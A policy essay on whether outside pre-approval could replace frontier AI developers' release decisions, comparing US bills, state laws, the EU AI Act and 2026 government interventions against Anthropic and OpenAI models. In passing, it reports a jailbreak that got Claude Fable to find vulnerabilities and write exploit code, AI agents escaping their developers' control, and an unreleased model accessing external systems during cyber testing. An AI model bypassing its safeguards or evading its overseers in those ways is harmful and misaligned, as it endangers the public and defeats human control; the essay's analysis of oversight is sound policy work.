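# Could outside approval replace AI developers' own judgment about releases?

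## What a release decision involves, and what replacing it would mean

A handful of companies train frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability that exists at the time. The company that trains a model, its developer, normally also decides whether to release it outside the company, and whether to offer it to a few partners, to paying customers, or to everyone as downloadable weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Several governments and legislators want to change this through pre-approval, a rule that a developer may not release a model until an outside body approves it. This approver could be a government agency or a private organization with a government licence. Whether its approval would replace the developer's own judgment or only add a second one depends on what the developer is judging.

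### From a trained model to a released one

Training does not end in a single finished object. Developers save copies of a model, known as snapshots, at various points along the way, and they keep variants of it too. Before the release of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, testers worked with several snapshots, among them a "helpful-only" one that lacks the usual safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). (Anthropic is one of the leading US developers; Claude is its family of models.)

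Staff often begin using a model well before customers do. Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review before giving staff access to another model, Claude Mythos Preview, because early signs in its training had worried the company. The review was meant to give some assurance that the model would not damage Anthropic's own systems. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026, and outside partners got the model in April.

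Meanwhile, the model goes through evaluations, which test what it can do or tends to do. The results are seldom clear-cut. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above Anthropic's 0.80 threshold for notable capability. Anthropic also asked specialists to rate the model's help with weapons scenarios from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it a 0.

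Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting a model to show its full ability. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens can score low even if it knows a lot about them, which is why Anthropic took several of its biology scores from the helpful-only snapshot. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Readers can't tell from a low score alone whether the model is weak or the testing was inadequate.

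The developer then compares the results with its safety framework, a published document that sets out which capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each level requires. Anthropic's framework has one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. A higher threshold covers models that could replace the few specialists needed to make a novel one. Anthropic found it hard to be sure whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed the lower threshold, and treated the model as if it had. It decided that the model fell short of the higher threshold, citing weak original ideas and poor strategic judgment, and held that view "with some uncertainty". The test scores did not settle either question. Anthropic was blunter about Mythos Preview, saying that the model had hit the ceiling of many of the most objective tests, which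 left noisy trend data and staff impressions that the company called "inherently subjective".

The developer next chooses safeguards, which are refusal training, filters, monitoring and restricted access, and decides who gets access to what. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable is on general sale with filters that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity, while Anthropic relaxes some of those filters in Mythos for people and organizations it has vetted. Anthropic made Fable's cybersecurity filters broad, knowing they would also block some harmless requests.

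OpenAI, another leading developer, went through a similar sequence within a month. On 7 August 2026 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability in its forthcoming model Astra. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met that threshold, meaning that with the right tools the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* called for stronger safeguards. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported the same day that the company still chose a broad release, but with the full cyber capabilities open only to a limited group of testers. The developer therefore decides which combination of model, filters and users to approve, as well as whether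 to release at all.

Developers publish a system card with the release, a technical report on how they built, tested and deployed the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, has sections on internal deployment and on evaluations by outside testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The product keeps changing after release. After releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic revised the model's biology filters to reduce false alarms, and versions 5.1 and 5.2 followed, as the list of announcements on its *Claude Fable 5.2* page shows.

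### Who says yes

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the company's safety framework, decide on releases. Under the current version of that framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the company's experts draft a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and colleagues criticize the draft. The two officials then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment. The board learns of the decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in who sits on the board. A model that arrives between reports gets its own shorter analysis.

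The board and the trust must give their own approval only when the argument for going ahead rests heavily on marginal risk, the idea that other developers' models pose much of the danger anyway. Outside reviewers have less power, since they can criticize as harshly as they like but cannot stop a release. The policy requires an outside review when the trust asks for one, or when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and so much of the report is withheld that public readers could not assess it. The company asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days.

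OpenAI's arrangement is similar. Under the Preparedness Framework it issued in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI (2025) wrote before the Paris AI summit that this committee has authority to delay a release until the company resolves safety concerns. Developers also write and revise the standards they apply. By August 2026, OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anthropic's policy went through five versions between late February and early July 2026.

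### Pre-approval and its neighbours

In public debate, people conflate several kinds of oversight that give the release decision to different parties. Asking who makes that decision is usually enough to tell them apart.

| Form of oversight | The question that identifies it |
|---|---|
| Pre-approval | Must the release of this model wait for an outside yes? |
| Audit | Does an outsider check the developer's conduct against its promises or the law, with no veto over release? |
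| Notification | Must the developer tell the government something, and may it then go ahead without an answer? |
| Licensing of the company | Does the permission belong to the firm, so that it covers models no outsider has examined? |
| Stop order | Is release free unless the government steps in? |
| Liability | Does the law act only after harm, by making the developer pay? |

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call the strict form of pre-approval "approval regulation". Under their definition, the regulator must both require a firm to test its product and use the data to decide whether the firm may proceed. The regulator probably has a higher bar than the firm, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would and follows the regulator's preferred methods more closely. Carpenter and Ezell argue that most of the cost comes from these tests rather than the decision itself. An approver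 could therefore change a developer's conduct a great deal even if it rarely refused a release.

Most existing oversight falls elsewhere in the table. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, which is notification. Illinois has mandated outside evaluation, which is a form of audit. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's body for testing AI models, examines models before release under voluntary agreements with five companies, but it has no veto. The nearest thing to a stop order came on 12 June 2026, when the US government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CSIS, a Washington think tank, covers all these cases in *Toward a Federal Framework*, its comparison of state, international and industry rules. The forms can also coexist. Drug companies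 face approval, inspection and lawsuits at once, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that a good case for one form doesn't count against the others.

### Three meanings of "replace"

Someone who wants an approver to replace the developer's judgment may have any of three things in mind.

In one form of outside approval, substitution, the approver decides whether the model is safe enough, and the developer's opinion on that point no longer counts. The developer still prepares the evidence and may decline to launch for commercial reasons.

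Another is a veto, under which a release needs approval from both the developer and an outside approver. The approver can only block releases that the developer has already decided to make, and it never sees the models that the developer holds back. The value of a veto depends on whether the developer keeps judging as carefully as before. Suppose the developer fails to catch one dangerous model in ten, and the approver does too. If their mistakes are independent, one dangerous model in a hundred gets past both. That figure rises towards one in ten if the developer becomes less careful because someone else is checking, or if the approver relies on the developer's tests and misses the same problems. So a law that creates only a veto could unintentionally lead to something like substitution, as developers get used to relying on the approver's judgment.

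The last is rule-setting, in which the approver says what a developer must show, and the developer runs the tests and applies the rule. Existing law mostly does not go even this far. The four duties that recur throughout the CSIS comparison are to have a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them, and the developer still decides much of what these involve. A stricter rule would narrow the developer's discretion without ending it, because someone has to decide whether a virology score of 0.81 and a split panel of chemists amount to crossing a threshold. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that one actor's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. Anything a developer does beyond the rule also remains its own choice. OpenAI (2026) already keeps a separate public framework for its legal duties and describes some of its internal practices as going further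 than the law.

Substitution is the ambitious claim, and the one most worth testing. Under a veto or a rule the developer plainly goes on judging.

### Why anyone wants an outsider to decide

The motive for requiring outside approval is the developer's conflict of interest. A developer earns money from a release and falls behind rivals while it waits. If the model then helps someone attack a hospital network or grow a pathogen, much of the harm falls on people who aren't the developer's customers. The US state bills in the CSIS comparison set the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage, and no developer would record the full loss in its accounts in advance.

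Some of the best evidence that competition weakens developers' rules comes from the developers. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk, changed its framework in April 2025 so that it would consider releasing one with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar model. Anthropic used to promise that it would bring its own models' risk down to an acceptable level whatever others did. It dropped that promise in 2026, arguing that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* observes that under the new system the company can report that risk across the industry is unacceptably high and still go ahead. Even if Anthropic's reasoning is sound, it is an argument for involving someone who isn't competing. Anthropic draws the same conclusion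 in its policy, which says that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to determine which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are adequate.

Critics of pre-approval can fairly cite two cases in which developers restrained themselves at some sacrifice. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release although its own policy did not require it to, and OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules. But both decisions rested on the discretion of a few executives, and nobody outside the companies can tell whether those executives would have decided the same way with a rival a month ahead.

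### The case for replacement, premise by premise

A conflict of interest is a reason to want a different judge. It does not show that a better one is available. For an approver's verdict to take over from the developer's, six things have to be true:

1. The approver can identify the thing it is approving, despite the snapshots, filters and access tiers.
2. It can learn what it needs to know about that thing, including what the developer knows.
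3. It is competent to judge the evidence, and independent of the company and of anyone else with a stake in the answer.
4. It has a standard that yields a verdict, so that honest people with the same evidence would mostly reach the same one.
5. The verdict comes in time to be useful and stays valid once the model is in use.
6. No important decision lies outside it, such as the decision to use a model internally for months beforehand.

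Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that let approval work for medicines, including an identifiable product, testing that the regulator can observe, and known ways to measure the risk. They doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions well enough to apply the same approval system without changes.

Replacing the developer's judgment requires all six premises to hold, because if any one fails, the developer still has to make part of the judgment. A veto can work with weaker versions of the premises. An approver that recognizes only some dangerous models still adds protection by blocking those, provided the developer keeps looking for the rest.

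## What the proposals would let an outside body decide

In early December 2026 the US Congress was considering three serious bills on frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, find that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system of evaluations, and would give the government the power to block a dangerous model. The bills differ in how much of the release decision they would take away from the developer.

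The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require pre-approval through a licensing regime for advanced models. Targeted News Service carried his announcement of the bill on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act, from House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and House Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models both before staff use them and before release. Targeted News Service reported that its sponsors published a discussion draft on 2 December, so the wording may still change. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three. It would rely on private bodies to check developers and would set no binding federal safety standards.

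In 2023 OpenAI argued for licensing powerful frontier models. According to CSIS, the federal government later came to worry about overregulation and opposed the states' attempts to regulate. The laws that passed in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped their developers' control in a series of incidents, and demands for oversight grew. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined organizations as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies in a letter to Senate leaders. They asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits as a minimum. They did not ask that developers be required to wait for approval, but less than three months later a senator put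 that requirement in a bill.

FRONTIER has also changed since it began in June as part of a larger discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. LawAI, a legal research group, opposed that draft but thought a similar bill would be an excellent first step if it had stronger federal powers and overrode fewer state laws. In July the sponsors reduced the draft to its core. A LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, called the result "a visibility bill at heart" with a strong power to issue emergency orders. The July version still barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of that bar.

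The revised FRONTIER bill does not override stronger state laws. Obernolte is no longer formally a sponsor, though Trahan says the two are still talking. The change on preemption is politically large. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that as recently as September, Senate negotiators had wanted to override state AI laws in the same draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. But the change makes little difference to who decides on a release, because under both versions of FRONTIER a developer can go ahead without asking.

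The comparison also includes two proposed bills and two existing laws. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, and Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers in 2026. The existing laws are Illinois's SB 315 and the European Union's AI Act.

| | What triggers review | Who tests | If the outside body stays silent | If it objects |
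|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | A planned release | Independent verification organizations | The developer must wait | The developer may not release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Planned internal use or release | Government evaluators inside the company | The developer waits for the tests, but after them the government must act to stop it | The Commerce Secretary can block the model |
| FRONTIER Act | Continuing assessment of the largest developers (July text) | Independent verification organizations | The developer may go ahead | The government can block the model |
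| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | A planned deployment | The Energy Department, with outside evaluators | Depends on whether developers must pass the tests or only take part | Depends on the same point |
| Anthropic's draft | Periodic evaluations | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | The developer may go ahead | The Commerce Department can ask a court to block the model |
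| Illinois SB 315 | The calendar, once a year from 2028 | Independent auditors | The developer may go ahead | The auditor has no veto |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's decision to investigate | The Commission or experts it appoints | The developer may go ahead | The Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |

### What sets off a review

The July FRONTIER text covered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the June draft had exempted companies with revenue of $50 million or less. The July text dropped that exemption for the basic duties, but it required only "very large" developers to hire an outside verifier. These were companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years.

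Under these thresholds, a well-funded laboratory that sold nothing would have escaped outside verification, whatever it trained. Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the official in charge could also raise the thresholds but not lower them. If a company fell below them by reaching the same capabilities with less computing power, the official could not have brought it back under the law.

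Whose judgment counts depends largely on which event triggers the review. MONITOR would require approval for release. Under such a rule, Anthropic could still have given its staff Claude Mythos Preview without approval, weeks before outside partners got it. The SAFE draft would have required testing before staff got the model.

SAFE would also give CAISI powers over development. CAISI could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. No other proposal here gives an outside body a comparable say over what a developer builds, as opposed to what it releases.

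Other arrangements call for reviews at regular intervals. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Anthropic's draft would have evaluators assess a company and its models periodically. Regular reviews work well for checking a company's habits but poorly for release decisions, because a developer could finish an audit in January, release a much stronger model in February, and not be audited again until the following January.

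Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can decide to evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents leave its compliance unclear, or when the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it is debatable how far this power covers models that developers use internally.

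### Who tests, and what they test

Under the SAFE draft, the government would do its own testing. MONITOR and FRONTIER would give that work to independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that a government licenses to assess developers or models. Before introducing his bill, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, described truly independent monitors inside AI companies as one of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law requiring every company to accept them. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) observes that calls for independent assessment now come from industry as well as from its critics.

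FRONTIER and MONITOR are both licensing bills, but they license different things. The July FRONTIER text licensed the verifiers, who would apply to the Commerce Department with a plan of their methods and evidence of their independence. MONITOR requires advance permission for the model itself.

In the July FRONTIER text, the verifier's main finding was about the company. The verifier judged the developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring of risks and measures against them. It had access to unredacted records at any time, so it could see far more than the public. The text never required it to approve a particular model, but it could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected and it had not flagged the problem.

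The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is closer to product testing. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that the Energy Department would run a programme to examine training data and model weights, with "red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and evaluations by third parties. Anthropic's draft would leave the testing to evaluators who register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

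### What the outside body must find

The July FRONTIER text set one test for assessing a model and another for stopping it. In ordinary assessments, the verifier asked whether a developer's protections were good enough that the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. To stop a model, the Commerce Secretary had to find an "imminent" catastrophic risk, meaning one that was present or impending.

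The gap between these tests could be large. If a verifier concluded that a model's risks outweighed its benefits but that no disaster was close, it could call for corrective action, and its report would presumably embarrass the company. But it would have no grounds to send the case to the Secretary for an emergency order. Failing the benefit test would therefore not have kept a model off the market, even though the test sounds like an approval standard.

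SAFE would go further by requiring models to meet safety standards that the government sets and letting the Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Maloy said that companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before powerful systems go into wide use. That puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas the July FRONTIER text put it on the government, which had to justify its order if the developer asked for a hearing.

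The burden of proof may decide more cases than the wording of the standard. If regulators faced evidence as unclear as Anthropic's on Mythos 5.1, they could block the release if the developer had to show safety, but would probably allow it if the government had to show danger.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill may not require developers to get a favourable finding. Nextgov reports that a developer could not deploy an advanced system in interstate or foreign commerce until it met the bill's safety criteria, which would make the bill an approval system. By contrast, ObjectSecurity, a security company, describes the condition as compliance with the programme's obligations, with penalties of at least $1 million a day for violations. A developer could meet that condition by handing over its model and cooperating with the tests, even if the results were bad.

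The second reading seems better. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), the programme's purpose is to give Congress data and lessons for later oversight. The U.S. Senate text requires a plan that would recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results. A programme that already amounted to licensing would have little need to recommend licensing requirements. The bill is perhaps best understood as compulsory research, with a sales ban for companies that refuse to take part.

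### What silence means

An approver may be short of staff or unable to reach a decision. The procedure for such cases could determine how much power the approver has.

Under a simple approval requirement such as MONITOR's, a developer cannot release a model if the regulator doesn't respond. Delay costs the developer money, so it has every reason to complain. Under a stop order, the developer can release the model unless the regulator intervenes. An understaffed regulator would then leave some models unexamined, and outsiders might not notice. SAFE falls between the two. Its evaluators would have to test a model before use, but as Hashim and colleagues describe it, the Secretary has a power to block a model rather than a duty to approve one.

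A deadline can turn the first kind of system into the second. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a framework that requires a CAISI evaluation before release but does not let CAISI block the release. The framework also lets the developer release the model if CAISI misses the deadline. The institute argues that such a requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity", and that the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

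I would put the point more strongly for a framework of that kind, if only because the incentives run the wrong way.

When a review has a deadline, a developer can use up the time by answering questions slowly, and the evaluator can do nothing about it. A deadline is much safer for the public if the countdown pauses while the evaluator waits for material from the developer.

### What happens after a no

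The July FRONTIER text describes the stop order in the most detail. Under it, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary, who can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, so together they can hold a model back for 135 days before the Secretary needs a fresh finding. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close for that. It can also demand a quick hearing and go to court. The penalty for violating an order is up to $10 million per violation per day.

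The July text also made this the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would have ruled out improvised measures like the export control directive of June 2026, at least where the government gave catastrophic risk as the reason. Developers would have accepted a real power to stop them in exchange for some protection from arbitrary orders.

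Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Politico published the draft in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the reporting.

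According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the department could not then issue an order itself. It would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from anything the evaluators had said. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

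AI safety advocates strongly criticized the draft. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the court has no matching instruction to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model available. Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a frontier model, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending one over catastrophic risk. Charlie Bullock of LawAI objected that evaluators could certify themselves, and expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nat Purser of AVERI wanted any law that overrides the states to create federal rules that can develop over time. Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model.

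Anthropic confirmed the draft and defended it as "sensible policies" that the company had been recommending to federal and state lawmakers since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier called a ten-year ban on state AI regulation "too blunt". The 2026 draft is narrower than that ban and spares child safety laws, but it would still displace the main state laws on frontier models.

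There is a respectable argument for involving a court. The government had already restricted Anthropic's models once in 2026, and even Hashim, who calls Anthropic's draft weak, describes the executive branch as capricious in its treatment of the company. Hashim also credits the draft with better provisions than FRONTIER's on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. But FRONTIER also gave developers access to a court, while letting the Secretary stop a model first and defend the order afterwards. Anthropic's draft would keep the model available until the government had persuaded a judge, which is a serious weakness if the risk is imminent.

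The European Commission can act against general-purpose AI models without a judge's permission. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate them, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026). Article 93 of the AI Act also allows it to have a model withdrawn or recalled. These are strong powers for an authority that does not approve releases in advance. They work best while a company can still switch the model off, and much less well once people have downloaded the weights.

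### Which proposals replace the developer's verdict

Only MONITOR and the SAFE draft come close to replacing developers' own judgment about releases. Even they would legally create only a veto, since a developer could still hold back a model that the outside body thought safe.

SAFE would transfer more of the judgment away from developers than MONITOR would. Under SAFE, the government would set the standard, run the tests and make the final decision on both internal use and release. MONITOR would leave the testing to private bodies and provides no comparable control over what happens inside the company before release. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A company that expects to pay for such harm would still have good reason to look for dangers that the government's evaluators missed, unless the courts come to treat a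 successful evaluation as a defence.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would create an outside veto over releases if it required developers to pass its tests. More likely, it would only require them to be tested, and the company would decide what to do about the results.

FRONTIER, Anthropic's draft and the EU's AI Act all leave the first decision about a release with the developer and let an outside body overrule it. None gives that body a full veto, because a release does not need its approval. The July FRONTIER text required large developers to publish a framework explaining how they review their risk assessments to decide whether to deploy a model and whether to use it internally. The government could set minimum requirements for that framework, but the company made the decision. Anthropic's draft would not even let the Commerce Department set standards.

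Illinois's SB 315 adds an audit. The auditor may find that a developer has behaved badly, and that finding may well influence customers, regulators or the company's board, but the auditor cannot stop a release.

SAFE, the most ambitious of these plans, would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress had passed the draft the week it appeared, that would have meant June 2028. Until then, SAFE would work much as FRONTIER does, with developers deciding on releases and the Secretary stepping in when something looked dangerous enough.

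## What happened when governments controlled releases

The bills in Congress are still proposals, but some governments have already controlled releases. In June 2026, US officials forced two Anthropic models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to hold back one of its models. China has required a security assessment for public AI services since 2023. India announced in March 2024 that untested models needed government permission, but dropped the idea two weeks later.

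### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a ceremony for a similar policy because he worried it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The process had begun in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company itself kept it from general release.

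The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

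Section 3(c) protects developers less than it seems to, because it says only that this section of the order creates no licensing power. A later clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law, and another prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court. An agency could still require a licence under another law, and the Commerce Department did so ten days later.

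The review is also narrow because its threshold depends on cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone grow a pathogen might not be covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order also gave no central role to CAISI, which was already testing models. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* cites reports that some officials had pushed for national security agencies to lead instead.

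### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same model with different safeguards. Fable was available to the public, while Mythos went only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including American customers. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described this as the first known US use of export control powers of this kind. Those powers can apply inside the country because US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner there as an export.

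According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, but said it had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that researchers at Amazon had found prompts that made Fable identify software vulnerabilities, and that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit one.

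Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but the government had not disclosed an analysis that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's.

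There was still a plausible reason to worry, because only Fable's safeguards kept a public product from being an exceptionally capable hacking tool. The Center for AI Safety argued that if people could easily bypass them, the risk might be large enough to justify intervention. Intervening on those grounds would require evidence of a broad bypass, but Anthropic said no tester had found one. The company also warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases, since no developer knows how to prevent every jailbreak.

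Anthropic and the government negotiated for the next two and a half weeks. The company trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let some US organizations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

It isn't clear what satisfied the government. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But the old safeguards were in place when the government ordered the suspension, so this finding makes the order harder to explain. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said publicly that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). In a letter described by DW, he tied the decision to commitments from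 Anthropic, including one to look proactively for security problems.

Anthropic publicly promised much more than a fix for one jailbreak. It offered government testers expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, technical staff to work with them, and a significant amount of computing power. Some of this continued earlier cooperation. But a company whose main product is offline can't easily refuse, and outsiders can't tell which promises Anthropic would have made anyway.

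Anthropic decided to release the model after weeks of testing in which the US government took part. The Commerce Department overruled that decision three days after launch, although nobody had reported any harm from the model. Early government testing therefore did not protect the developer from a later government objection. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick what legal authority, technical evaluations and standards of evidence the order was based on. The Office of Representative Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* gives 26 June as their deadline for an answer. The government partly restored access to Mythos that same day.

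### The hold on GPT-5.6

Before the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked the company to limit the model to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release.

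OpenAI agreed to a staggered rollout and began a limited preview on 26 June. Quartz reported that the first group had 20 partners and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff the government was approving access customer by customer. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that, in practice, OpenAI sent names and the government gave feedback.

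Under its own rules, OpenAI could have gone ahead, because its tests had put the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, below the "Critical" cyber threshold in its safety framework. The model found bugs in the code behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI acknowledged in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model, and gave this as one reason for a phased release. But the company said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those defending computer systems.

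In a post quoted by teiss, Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers". A regulator can in principle apply the same test to every developer's models, but if it approves customers one at a time, it has to judge thousands of organizations it may know little about, and can do favours for some of them.

CAISI did more testing while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 broadly, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported this the next day. The model went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

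Altman said afterwards that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, who included Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He didn't say what the changes were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). They might have been important safety improvements or minor adjustments to please officials. Without knowing what changed, other developers can't copy any improvements, and the public can't judge whether the delay was worthwhile.

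### The unpublished framework

Both disputes took place before the government had written the review procedure that the June order called for. The government met its deadline at the start of August but declined to publish the procedure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes an official as saying, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them."

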